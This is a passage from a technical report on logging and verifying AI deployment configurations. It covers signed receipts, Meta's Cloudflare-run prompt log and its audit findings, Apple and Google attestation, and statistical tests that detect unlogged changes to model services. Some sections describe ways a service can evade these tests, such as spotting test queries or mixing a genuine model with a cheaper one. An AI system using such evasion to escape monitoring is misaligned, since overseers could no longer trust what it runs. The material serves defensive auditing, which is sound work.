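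Faster methods check less of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts proving times from minutes to milliseconds by revealing only a few random paths through the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves random pieces of a 70-billion-parameter model, but in that test any single faulty piece had only a 3 in 161 chance of being sampled.

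### Formats for decisions and agent actions

Phala's receipt format is one of the few published in 2026 that are in commercial use. According to Phala, each receipt contains hashes of the request and response and records whether Phala's gateway verified the machine behind the model. To check a receipt, users need special software and their own list of approved software releases.

Other formats exist as prototypes. Abak's beta software keeps separate records of a decision, the resulting instruction, the action taken and its observed effect, because a signed order to stop an agent does not show that the agent stopped. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) implements a Merkle-tree log of agents' actions on a user's own computer. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records who approved each action and what it changed, adding about 48 microseconds per action. It guarantees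 the integrity of recorded events but not that every event is recorded.

Tsyrulnikov's format is still an individual Internet-Draft. Tsyrulnikov leaves separate system-prompt hashes and integration with transparency logs to future versions, so anyone adopting the format for a configuration log would have to add both. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), also an individual Internet-Draft, describes a compact format that ties a decision to a request hash.

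*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request, rather than the agent's operator, sign the receipt. If the example provider's assistant ordered medicine, the pharmacy would sign a record of the order, which the provider could neither forge nor deny. The pharmacy would not know which system prompt led to the order, so an investigator would also need the provider's receipt.

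### Keeping receipts from identifying users

A receipt contains no message text, but without a nonce an outsider could guess a common health question and check the guess against the hash, as with an unsalted threshold. Guan recommends nonces for this reason, but the format copies the nonce into the signed record, so anyone who obtains the record can still test guesses. The example provider's app should store the nonce separately and reveal it only to someone who needs to check the conversation. The response hash needs the nonce too, because a standard refusal is as easy to guess as a short question.

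The configuration identifier can also identify a user. If a hospital group has its own settings, a receipt with the identifier for those settings links its holder to the group. The minimum of 10,000 people per variant protects ordinary users, but business customers should treat their receipts as confidential.

An exact time on a receipt could let an employer match it to the employer's network records. Rounding to the minute would hide each answer among about 13,900 others. The provider could still identify the user, because it can keep a list of the receipts it signed and who received them. An employee who publishes a receipt to expose misconduct therefore reveals their account to the provider, unless the request went through anonymous routing.

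Publishing receipts would add to these risks. *Notarized Agents* puts receipts in a public log but encrypts their contents so that only the agent's owner can read them. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the details of each action under its own key and store them outside the log, so an operator can open individual records for an auditor without exposing the rest. But a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could open every record in it.

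The example provider can send each receipt only to the user, whose app stores it with the conversation, rather than publishing it. At five answers a day, a year of receipts takes up about 440 kilobytes. Users who volunteer receipts to an auditor counting variants can keep their nonces private, because the auditor needs only the variant number and a valid signature for the count. When a user deletes a conversation, the app should also delete the receipt and nonce.

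## Logs already running at Apple, Google and Meta

Apple, Google and Meta already combine attestation with published records for some of their consumer AI features. They do this to protect privacy, so that a phone sends private data only to a server that can show which software it runs. Meta's record is the closest of the three to a configuration log because it covers prompts and filter thresholds as well as code.

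### What Meta records

In April 2025, Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* announced a system for AI features such as message summaries. The models run in virtual machines whose memory the processor encrypts, so that Meta's staff can't read the messages. A program called the orchestrator receives each request and passes it to a predictor, which runs the language model.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a white paper last updated on 20 October 2026, describes the log. Cloudflare runs it and divides it into twelve sections called namespaces:

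| Subject | Namespaces |
|---|---|
| Software | Base images of the orchestrator and the predictor; the application that runs on each; the model's runtime cache |
| Model and instructions | Language model; prompts |
| Safety and content | Thresholds for integrity checks; an integrity database; a list of trending topics |
| Trust | Processor certificates; a list of revoked items |

The prompts, thresholds and trending topics matter most for a configuration log because changing any of them could alter answers while the code stays the same. In Meta's system, each change needs a new dated entry. But the log covers only Private Processing and has no namespace for WhatsApp's support chatbot, so it could not have shown when someone added the hidden notes that Redact found in the help pages in October 2026.

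Meta sorts the logged items into five types. Eligible researchers can obtain three of them: binaries (finished programs), revocation lists and the identities of authorised machines. The other two, models and system prompts, are private. Meta doesn't assign the thresholds, the integrity database or the topic list to any type, so it is unclear whether researchers can read them.

An entry contains much less information than the example provider's entries. When NCC Group reviewed the system in 2025, Cloudflare's signed message had five fields: a version number, the namespace, a timestamp, a sequence number called an epoch, and the item's hash. It had no field for the reason, the approver or the affected users.

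### How a new prompt reaches users

Meta's release process has five steps:

1. Meta archives the new item.
2. It sends the item's hash to Cloudflare.
3. Cloudflare adds the hash to the log and returns a signature.
4. Meta stores the hash with the item.
5. If the item is one of the three auditable types, Meta releases it to researchers. It may wait, typically up to 90 days, if the item contains a security fix that another company has asked it to keep confidential.

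A virtual machine loads a prompt only after checking Cloudflare's signature. When a phone connects, the machine sends an attestation together with the signatures for the software and prompts it has loaded. The phone checks that the attestation comes from a genuine AMD processor with recent enough firmware, and that it includes a random number the phone has just chosen. Then it checks that each item:

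- belongs to a namespace that the app trusts;
- carries a valid signature from a trusted key;
- has not expired;
- comes with a valid revocation list;
- does not appear on that list.

The app has AMD's root key and Cloudflare's public key built in, so Meta's servers can't substitute others. If a check fails, the app closes the connection without sending any messages. It can therefore refuse an unlogged prompt, which an ordinary chatbot's app cannot do.

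However, none of the checks requires the newest prompt. Expiry times vary by type. Models change irregularly and stay valid for months, while Meta updates the base image weekly and lets each version expire after a few weeks. Meta publishes a new revocation list every three hours, and each list's signature lasts 24 hours. A server that presented an old list could therefore keep using a withdrawn prompt for up to a day.

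In April 2025, NCC Group found that every type of item stayed valid for 90 days. The example provider edits its prompts and tool lists ten times a day, so phones would accept about 900 superseded versions unless the provider revoked them. For settings that change this often, an app should also check for the latest entry.

### Two audits

Meta hired two security firms to examine the system in early 2025. Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on it, and its *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 findings, eight of them high-severity. The final version of the full report, by Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), records that by August Meta had resolved 16 findings, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how Meta fixed some of the most notable problems.

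NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review, according to Bakos Lang. Its report, *Security and Privacy Assessment* by Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), contains 21 findings, 16 of which Meta had fixed by the end of the review. Neither firm found that Meta could read or keep users' messages in normal operation.

Six of Trail of Bits' findings are especially useful to someone building a configuration log:

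| No. | Problem | Severity | Status in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Outsiders cannot rebuild the software images | High | Partly resolved |
| 19 | Hashes leave out file names | Low | Unresolved |
| 20 | Phones accept entries from test logs | High | Resolved |
| 21 | Log signatures never expire | Informational | Resolved |
| 23 | The service starts even if a check fails | Low | Resolved |
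| 27 | Cloudflare and Meta could jointly rewrite history | Informational | Unresolved |

The auditors rated severity by the risks Meta asked them to consider, mainly the exposure of private messages. Findings 19 and 27 would be much more severe in a log meant to show which instructions a model received.

### File names missing from the hash

Meta's prompts and models are sets of files. To hash a set, Meta's software hashed the content of each file, put the results in alphabetical order of file name, and hashed them together. The names determined the order but were not part of the hash. Hess and colleagues give an example with two prompts:

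```
Logged set
  summarize_long_conversations.json     LONG PROMPT
  summarize_short_conversations.json    SHORT PROMPT

Altered set
  ignored.json                          LONG PROMPT
  summarize_long_conversations.json     SHORT PROMPT
```

In both sets, the file with the long prompt comes first alphabetically, so both produce the same hash:

$$H(H(\text{LONG PROMPT}) \,\|\, H(\text{SHORT PROMPT}))$$

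With the altered set, the server would summarise long conversations using the prompt written for short ones, and Cloudflare's signature would still be valid. A reviewer who had read both prompts would be wrong about which one the model received. Reviewers might also skim a file that the software doesn't seem to use, even though renaming could later bring it into use.

The auditors recommended packing the files into one archive that preserves their names, and hashing the archive. They also advised including the item's purpose in the hash and having the server check it before loading the item. For two files, a builder could use

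$$H(\text{purpose} \,\|\, \text{name}_1 \,\|\, H(\text{file}_1) \,\|\, \text{name}_2 \,\|\, H(\text{file}_2))$$

with the length of the purpose and of each name written in front of it.

Meta replied that private items contain no code that could run unmeasured, and that code reviews and access controls make the attack less feasible. That addresses the danger to users' messages, but the logged hash would still not show which prompt the model used for which task. The report's executive summary counts this finding as resolved, but its detailed fix review marks it as unresolved and includes Meta's reply.

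### Checks that accepted too much

Cloudflare kept both test and production logs for Meta, and each signed entry included the name of the log it came from. Phones did not check the name, so they would have trusted a machine whose software appeared only in an unmonitored test log with few access controls.

Meta fixed this by giving the app a list of trusted namespaces. The auditors also wanted the app to accept only one kind of machine for each connection, so that a request for one service could not reach another. The 2026 white paper describes such a rule, under which phones accept only the orchestrator's namespace for the machine they contact. The example provider already plans a separate key for its test log. Its apps should also check the log's name, because a signed label gives no protection if the software never reads it.

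Without expiry, a server could keep presenting an old software image with a known security hole. Trail of Bits rated this gap as informational, while NCC Group rated it as medium risk. Bakos Lang and colleagues pointed out that Meta could have blocked an old image by updating the app, but that an update can take up to three months to reach users' phones. The fix made base images expire after three weeks. Trail of Bits suggested going further by re-signing every item daily.

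Expiry also depends on a reliable clock. Phones usually get the time from the network, but a virtual machine normally gets it from its host computer. In this design the host is a potential attacker, and it could make an expired item look valid by setting the clock back. The orchestrator therefore uses the later of its own time and the time sent by the user's phone. The 2026 version also gets an authenticated time over the network when it starts.

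Finding 23 was that the main service started even when the checking program reported an error, and users had no way to notice. The auditors showed this by altering a private item so that it no longer matched its logged hash. NCC Group found a similar fault in the code that checks attestations, which verified a log signature if the server sent one but continued without one if it didn't. Meta fixed both problems, and Trail of Bits confirmed in a test that the service no longer starts after a failed check.

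A provider can find such faults by testing whether its software rejects bad settings. The example provider should try to load a prompt with an altered hash, one with no proof, one with an expired proof and one from the test log. All four attempts should fail, and the provider should repeat them whenever it changes the loader. Tests that use only valid settings would have missed every fault in this group.

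### Images that outsiders cannot rebuild

Tinfoil's reproducible builds let outsiders check a logged program against its source code. Outsiders could not do this with Meta's images because some parts came from internal storage where a developer could replace them, and no automatic build would have exposed the substitution.

Meta has since automated its builds, recorded the hashes of the outside components and based the predictor on vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. These changes give Meta itself more confidence in the images, but as of August 2025 outsiders still could not reproduce a complete image. Meta said it was working towards this.

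Hess and colleagues also recommended requiring two engineers from independent teams to publish a hash. One would take responsibility for the change, and the other would confirm that the hash came from an automatic build of it. The example provider should adopt this rule for its filters and serving code. A prompt needs no rebuilding, because anyone with the text can hash it directly.

### A history that two companies could rewrite

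A footnote in the white paper describes the log as "a simple log maintained by a third party", not one based on a Merkle tree. Researchers can download the numbered and individually signed epochs from Cloudflare, but when Trail of Bits examined the log, nothing linked one epoch to the next.

Suppose one researcher downloads epoch 50 in May, and Cloudflare gives another researcher a different hash for epoch 50 in October, both with valid signatures. They would discover the conflict only by comparing every epoch, and someone who had saved only the latest one would have nothing to compare. The auditors proposed a hash chain as a quick fix and a Merkle tree in the longer term.

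Finding 27 is classed as informational because Meta had excluded collusion with Cloudflare from the review. Meta replied that such an attack would require two separate companies to cooperate, and that future versions would let outsiders verify the log cryptographically. More than a year later, the footnote still describes a simple log. Both companies have experience with a stronger design, since Cloudflare already audits the tree behind WhatsApp's directory of encryption keys.

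Bakos Lang and colleagues objected to the term "inclusion proof" in Meta's documents because the phone only checks that Cloudflare signed the item and doesn't recompute a root hash. Cloudflare alone can therefore vouch for a false history, whereas the example provider would need to corrupt three of its seven witnesses. The NCC Group report adds that Cloudflare's contractual duties are to Meta, not to WhatsApp's users, who ultimately rely on Cloudflare's concern for its reputation.

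### Who can read Meta's prompts

The sources disagree about whether anyone outside Meta reads the private items. According to Trail of Bits, contracted reviewers can examine models and system prompts under non-disclosure agreements. The NCC Group report says such reviewers would be the only outsiders with access, though the hashes would be public. NCC Group also read the three prompts then in use and judged them fit for their tasks, which were summarising long conversations, summarising short ones and checking the summaries. But the 2026 white paper says that private items "are maintained internally", and its section on them mentions no outside reviewers.

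Meta may have ended the arrangement, or the phrase may refer only to where it stores the files. The log is stronger evidence if independent reviewers receive each prompt when Meta logs it, because the entries are then escrowed. If nobody outside Meta holds the text, the public has only a hash. NCC Group read three prompts in early 2025, but that review does not cover the prompts Meta has introduced since.

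Meta could settle the question by naming the reviewers and stating how soon they receive each new prompt. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggested depositing private items with a third party, who could later prove what the machines had been running. They also called for a fixed procedure for repeated reviews.

The hashing method Trail of Bits examined did not include a salt. If Meta hashes its threshold file the same way, an outsider who learned the file's layout could guess the values.

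### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. At the time, Apple promised to record the measurements of all code on the servers in an append-only log, so that nobody could remove a release undetected. Users' devices send data only to servers that can attest to running software listed in the log.

Apple also promised to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it or once relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. Trail of Bits urged Meta to set a similar fixed limit. But 90 days would be too long for prompts, because a provider that changed a prompt every week could replace it a dozen times before anyone outside read the first version.

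In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's cloud, where it runs on Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips. Apple keeps control of the software there, and its devices trust only software it has approved. Apple promised to publish all the binaries and to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode through its bug bounty programme. It planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

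For this expansion, Apple added an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the system. An attestation shows that a processor is genuine but not who owns it, so an attacker could use a compromised chip from elsewhere to impersonate a server. Meta's log of processor certificates addresses the same risk, which both of its auditors had raised. Apple also requires hardware from two independent vendors to attest to the software on any component that could leak user data.

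In announcing the expansion, Apple committed to publishing code but did not mention prompts or runtime settings. If Apple keeps a prompt inside a logged software image, editing the prompt changes the image's hash and readers see a new release, but they would have to compare the old and new images to learn that the prompt had changed. If the device sends the prompt with each request, or the server loads it separately, an edit might not appear in the software log. Meta's separate namespace for prompts is a better model for a configuration log, because the entry shows which component changed.

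### Google's Private AI Compute

Google also has a public ledger for Private AI Compute, and the service's technical brief links to instructions for it. The brief also links to NCC Group's review of the service. The review's finding about timing in the relay concerns users' anonymity rather than the ledger.

Someone using Google's ledger to track changes in answers should first establish whether it covers prompts and thresholds. The table compares what the three companies' logs offer someone looking for such a change:

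| System | What the log covers | Who runs it | Who can read it | What a prompt change would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Server software, with a separate ledger for hardware in Google's cloud | Apple | Anyone; software images follow within 90 days | A new release if the prompt is inside a logged image; otherwise possibly nothing |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Items in Google's published ledger | Google | Anyone, using Google's instructions | A new entry only if the ledger covers prompts |
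| Meta's Private Processing | Software, models, prompts, thresholds, topic lists, processors and revocations | Cloudflare | Anyone can read hashes and times; eligible researchers can get the software | The time and a new hash, but not the text or the reason |

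## Testing from outside for changes that were never logged

Receipts, witnesses and inclusion proofs can't show that a provider logged every change. But an outsider can ask the service the same questions at regular intervals, and investigate if its answers change and no log entry explains why.

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random and rarely answers the same question the same way twice, so the tester has to compare two sets of answers rather than single ones and decide whether they differ by more than chance would allow. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem, and an *equality test* solves it for AI outputs.

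### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the method on which most later work builds. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the service gave answer $y$ to question $x$ on Monday, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the same probability on Tuesday. The test starts from the *null hypothesis* that nothing has changed:

$$H_0: \; P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every question } x \text{ in the test}$$

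The tester then works through these steps:

1. Collect ten answers to each of 25 questions on Monday, and ten more to each on Tuesday.
2. Take pairs of answers to the same question and count the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word).
3. Calculate $D = S_{PP} + S_{QQ} - 2S_{PQ}$, where $S_{PP}$ is the average count for two Monday answers, $S_{QQ}$ for two Tuesday answers and $S_{PQ}$ for one of each.
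4. Shuffle the answers to each question into two random groups, recalculate $D$, and repeat this 1,000 times.
5. Raise an alarm if fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a $D$ as large as the real one.

Suppose two answers from the same day, Monday or Tuesday, agree on average at 20 of their 50 positions, but a Monday answer and a Tuesday answer agree at only 14. Then $D = 20 + 20 - 2 \times 14 = 12$. An unchanged service would give a value near zero. If only three of the 1,000 shuffles give a value of 12 or more, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

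The 1% limit applies to the *false-alarm rate*, the share of tests on an unchanged service that raise an alarm. The test's *power* is the share of real changes it catches. For a given number of answers, lowering the false-alarm rate also lowers the power.

Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% with 250 answers on each side and a 5% false-alarm rate. The altered models in that trial were either watermarked or *quantised*, meaning their weights were stored at lower precision to save memory. The test detected every swap of one model for another, except between members of Meta's Llama family, where power fell to about 75%.

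In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) offering four Llama models. They compared each endpoint's answers with those produced by Meta's published weights, and passed the endpoint if its answers were consistent with the weights running at either of two common numerical precisions. Eleven endpoints failed, and some of their answers differed more from those of Meta's weights than a different model's would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

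A closed model has no published weights to compare against, so outsiders must use the same service at an earlier date as the baseline.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer from the service to each of 100 questions. The tester runs the genuine model locally 100 times per question, then ranks the service's answer among those 100 by how predictable its words are under the genuine model. If the service runs the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly. The questions come from real conversations, so a provider would struggle to recognise them as a test. The test reliably detected hidden system prompts written to break a model's safety rules, but it rarely detected 8-bit quantisation in two of the three models tried.

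A model gives every possible token a probability before choosing one, and some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x", requests one token in reply and records these values. The values vary between identical requests, partly because other users' requests share the same chips, so the method averages ten readings from each period and uses a permutation test to check whether the averages differ by more than chance. It detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly readings would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test on the same schedule.

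A follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, uses only the text of replies. It finds questions for which two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the reply. Even at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model always choose its most probable token, repeated requests return sometimes one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so that only one of them appears. The tester asks five of these questions three times each. If the ties were even, a single question would give three identical replies 25% of the time, but all five would do so only 0.1% of the time. Running the full test every hour costs about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

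Chauvin and colleagues watched 53 endpoints this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog explained one of them, recording that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one on 29 January. The other seven remain suspicions, which a tester with access to a log could settle in minutes.

| Test | Access needed | Answers per test |
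|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | Text | 250 |
| Rank-based test | Text, and the genuine model's weights | 100 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 10 |
| Tied first tokens | Text at temperature zero, with the first token visible | 15 |

Access to a model's ordinary text output is the safest kind to rely on. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran text comparisons on recent closed models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The rank-based test works only for models with public weights, unless a regulator obtains the weights of other models.

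Log-probabilities are less dependable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google's Vertex AI offered them, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock did not. Later that year, Chauvin and colleagues found them at 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. A tester who relies on log-probabilities or very short requests should also keep a text comparison running.

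The search found tied first tokens at 78% of 131 endpoints. It failed at two because they hid the model's reasoning, which contains the first token.

Consumer apps usually offer neither log-probabilities nor a temperature setting, but they still need direct testing, because a tester who used only Anthropic's API would have missed all three Claude Code faults of spring 2026.

A cooperative provider could make testing easier. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a secret watermark in the summaries that some models give of their reasoning. The watermark identifies the model's family and size, so it would not reveal an edited system prompt.

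### What sets off an alarm

An equality test responds to any sufficiently large change in the answers, whatever the cause. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave five models a system message of a single space without changing their weights. Gao and colleagues' test flagged three of the five. Across three system messages of different lengths, it flagged 10 of 15 cases, and the rank-based test flagged 8.

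These alarms are false for someone trying to prove that a provider swapped the model, but most would be correct for someone checking a configuration log, because a provider that adds a system message should log it. The sensitivity is a problem only when the cause lies outside the configuration. Zhu and colleagues traced one alarm to an endpoint that left out the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the text comparison's alarm rate fell from 100% to 21%. An update to either the provider's software or the tester's could cause such a difference.

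Wang and colleagues' own test can help narrow the cause. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and records which one the model picks. Over 1,000 requests, these choices distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, but the added system messages caused only one alarm in 15 cases. If the text comparison raises an alarm and the tool test does not, an edited prompt is more likely than a new model.

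Many services report the number of input tokens for billing, which gives testers another clue. If a tester's question has 40 tokens and the service reports 65, the provider has probably added 25. A jump in the number of added tokens with no logged prompt edit deserves investigation. This check misses rewrites that leave the prompt the same length.

Outside tests can also mistake honest changes for cheating. Lu and colleagues ran one model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine legitimate configurations, for example with its reasoning switched off. When they compared each only with the default configuration, their own test wrongly flagged 68.6% of honest services. Collecting four times as much evidence raised the average false-positive rate across six setups from 23.7% to 37.0%, because the differences were real. Tolerating small differences did not help either, since some honest settings altered behaviour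 more than tampering with the weights did.

Their remedy is to compare the service with every authorised configuration and accuse it only if none explains all the evidence. This cut the rate for Qwen3.5-27B to 1.4%. A configuration log supplies the list of authorised configurations. If the example provider runs 20 variants, the tester needs about 5,000 baseline answers, 250 for each. But an unlogged configuration could go undetected if it resembles any one of the 20. If responses carry receipts, the tester should compare each answer only with the variant named in its receipt.

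### A log with no quiet days

Any of 200 logged changes could explain a difference between the example provider's Monday and Tuesday answers, so detecting one would provide almost no evidence of unlogged changes. Comparing a service with its own past suits a dated model name whose settings rarely change, but not a busy chat assistant.

A regulator could solve this by requiring the provider to run a reference copy, an attested machine that always loads the configuration currently in the log. Testers would send the same questions to the copy and the live service at the same time. Logged changes would reach both together, so a difference in answers would point to something outside the log. Unlike a comparison with the live service's past answers, this test would also expose a mismatch that existed before testing began. The copy should use the same kind of chips as the live service, because different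 hardware can also change answers.

### False alarms and repeats

Suppose a monitoring group tests 50 services once a day with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If no service ever changes, the group still gets

$$50 \times 365 \times 0.01 \approx 183$$

alarms a year. If it repeats the test after each alarm and acts only when the second test agrees, about two remain.

The repeat test has to be independent of the first. A tester can collect new answers today but can't go back to Monday for a new baseline, and a baseline that was unrepresentative by chance would distort both tests. The group should therefore collect twice as many baseline answers as one test needs and save half for the repeat.

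Repeating the test also loses some real changes. If each test has a power of 80%, both will catch a change only 64% of the time. The group can recover most of the loss by making the second test larger, which is affordable because it runs so rarely:

| Rule | False alarms a year | Real changes caught |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 183 | 80% |
| Two equal tests must agree | 1.8 | 64% |
| Second test is larger, with 98% power | 1.8 | 78% |

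A power of 80% is realistic for large changes. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the audit of unofficial resellers mentioned earlier, checked Gao and colleagues' test on endpoints running known models. At a nominal 5% false-positive limit, the test wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest cases and missed 18.67% of substitutions. Requiring a second positive result would raise the misses to about 34% if the two tests failed independently, but a change that has no effect on the chosen questions will escape both.

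A confirmed alarm is more likely to be true if providers hide changes often. If the 50 services make ten unlogged changes a year, the third rule catches about eight of them and raises two false alarms. If they make only one a year, most confirmed alarms are false. Before naming a company, the group should run a third test on fresh data, which would reduce false alarms to about one every 55 years.

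A daily test has a one in four chance of falling within a prompt edit that lasts six hours. A repeat the next day would find nothing, so the repeat should start within minutes of the first test. Testing every hour would catch more of these short edits, but at the 1% rate, 50 services would then produce 4,380 false alarms a year.

*Sequential tests* avoid this by accumulating evidence. After each round, the tester calculates an *e-value*, a number that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed, and multiplies it by all the earlier ones. If the service hasn't changed, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the tester checks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes this guarantee.

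The drawback is a delay in detecting small changes, a trade-off that *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out formally. The monitoring system in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) sends 800 short requests in each round and combines the rounds using e-values. In trials, it detected a new model, new serving software and quantisation in the first round after the change, but took 18 rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) treats a test that is still undecided after its last query as indeterminate, not as a pass, and a monitor of configuration logs should do the same.

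### From an alarm to an accusation

A tester who gets an alarm should take these steps before accusing anyone:

1. **Repeat the test at once,** with new answers and the reserved baseline. Use several accounts, because a routing fault can affect one user for days and spare another.
2. **Check the log.** Look for recent entries, start times that have just passed, and test variants that include the tester's accounts. Wait until the merge delay has expired before calling a change unlogged.
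3. **Rule out noise.** Run the same software on a model that the tester controls, and look at how the service behaved in earlier weeks. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues recorded a change at nearly every check of one model hosted by DeepInfra, and none for the same model hosted by its developer, Moonshot. An isolated alarm means little for a service that fluctuates that much.
4. **Narrow down the cause** with token counts, the tool test and questions on particular topics.
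5. **Ask the provider** what differed between two exact times, and allow perhaps a week for a reply, or a day if the new answers are dangerous. An escrow reviewer with access to server records could check the reply.
6. **Publish the questions, answers, times and code,** along with the provider's reply. Include the number of tests that raised no alarm, because one alarm in 18,000 tests is much weaker evidence than one in ten.

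Providers sometimes confirm a suspected change when asked. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a model served by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had changed hardware suppliers after a machine failed. A provider with a configuration log should record even an innocent change like this, because hardware can affect answers. But when Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about suspected changes in the summer of 2025, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

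Testers should publish only what their evidence supports, for example that the answers changed between Monday and Tuesday and that the log has no entry explaining the change. Others can check that claim. An equality test alone cannot show that the provider secretly replaced the model, and Wang and colleagues warn that a failed test does not prove substitution or misconduct.

### What silence leaves open

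A test that detects no change is weak evidence that nothing changed. Suppose a tester reads 250 randomly chosen answers and finds none affected by a hidden instruction. At 95% confidence, the instruction could still affect up to 1.2% of answers, or 240,000 a day at the example provider.

Changes that affect only some requests are hard to detect even with a good method. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, *API-TAIL* (2026) detected it with 200 queries between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. The routing error at Anthropic in August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, which would be about two answers in a sample of 250.

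The choice of questions matters more for detecting a change to a filter threshold than for detecting fine-tuning. Fine-tuning tends to affect answers on unrelated subjects too. Gao and colleagues, for example, could detect training on computer code from the way a model continued Wikipedia articles. Changing a filter threshold has no such side effects. If the example provider secretly raised its medical-risk threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, only drafts that scored between the two would be affected. If one answer in 2,000 fell in that range, a general sample of 250 would have a 12% chance of including at least one.

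The tester should therefore write separate sets of questions for sensitive subjects such as medicines and elections, including some questions designed to score close to a filter's threshold. Testing ten sets separately would produce ten times as many false alarms, so each set needs a stricter false-alarm limit of 0.1%.

A provider can also recognise the tests. A request consisting of "x" is easy to spot, and an equality test has to ask the same questions before and after a change. One defence is a large private pool of ordinary questions, each asked once for the baseline and once later, then retired. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices. It passed their test on the questions used in training but failed on new ones. Mixing the genuine model with a cheaper one was a more effective way to evade the test. When they sent half the requests to each, the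 service passed in both cases they tried.

Changes that affect only rare situations are the hardest to find. One of WhatsApp's hidden notes applied only to people who had lost their phone or number and could not delete their account. To detect the change, a tester would have had to describe that exact situation both before and after someone added the note.

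## Reading a logged change: what a verifier can conclude

When a tester traces a shift in answers to a log entry, or a monitor finds an entry that looks worrying, they next have to work out what the change did. How much they can learn depends on how much the provider has disclosed.

### From a bare hash to test results

In its entry of 12 November, the example provider replaced one sentence of the system prompt and moved from version 7 to version 8 of its medical-risk filter. The threshold stayed at 0.80.

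A reader who has only the hashes can tell that the prompt and the filter changed at 10:15 UTC and that the threshold did not. The filter's new hash could mean that the filter was retrained or that a comment in its code was corrected. The reader can still compare the time of the change with users' complaints or run an equality test.

With an escrowed entry, a reviewer has seen the content and the public relies on the reviewer's report. The reliability of that report depends on the reviewer's independence and on what the reviewer looked for. A reviewer could open the commitment and correctly report that "the threshold is still 0.80", but readers might wrongly infer that the assistant blocks as much as before.

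If the log includes the full text of an instruction, anyone can see that the assistant should now state the maximum dose on the packet, and can write test questions about doses. Reading the text is also the quickest way to catch a change of policy. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, note that Anthropic's published prompts changed within months from permitting some sexual or violent creative writing to prohibiting graphic examples entirely. But the text doesn't show how often the model follows it, and reading doesn't help a verifier check a filter, which consists mostly of numbers.

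A reader needs test results to conclude anything about behaviour. Suppose the provider ran both filters on the draft answers to the same 10,000 requests. Version 7 scored 120 of them above 0.80, and version 8 scored 45 above it. Blocking has fallen by 62.5%, even though the setting looks unchanged. At 20 million answers a day, the assistant would block 90,000 instead of 240,000, so 150,000 more would reach users.

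Whether that is good or bad depends on which answers they are. Suppose doctors judge that 40 of the 10,000 drafts were dangerous:

| Filter | Dangerous drafts blocked | Harmless drafts blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Version 8, if it is more accurate | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Version 8, if it is more lenient | 15 | 30 | 45 |

The provider said it made the change because version 8 catches more overdose advice. If all the dangerous drafts contained overdose advice, that reason could be true or false for the same total number of blocked drafts, depending on how many of them were dangerous. The entry therefore needs to include that breakdown as well as the total.

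### Grok's prompt edits of July 2025

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the unauthorised edit of May 2025, so two months later outsiders could read its changes in full:

| July 2025 | Change | Published? |
|---|---|---|
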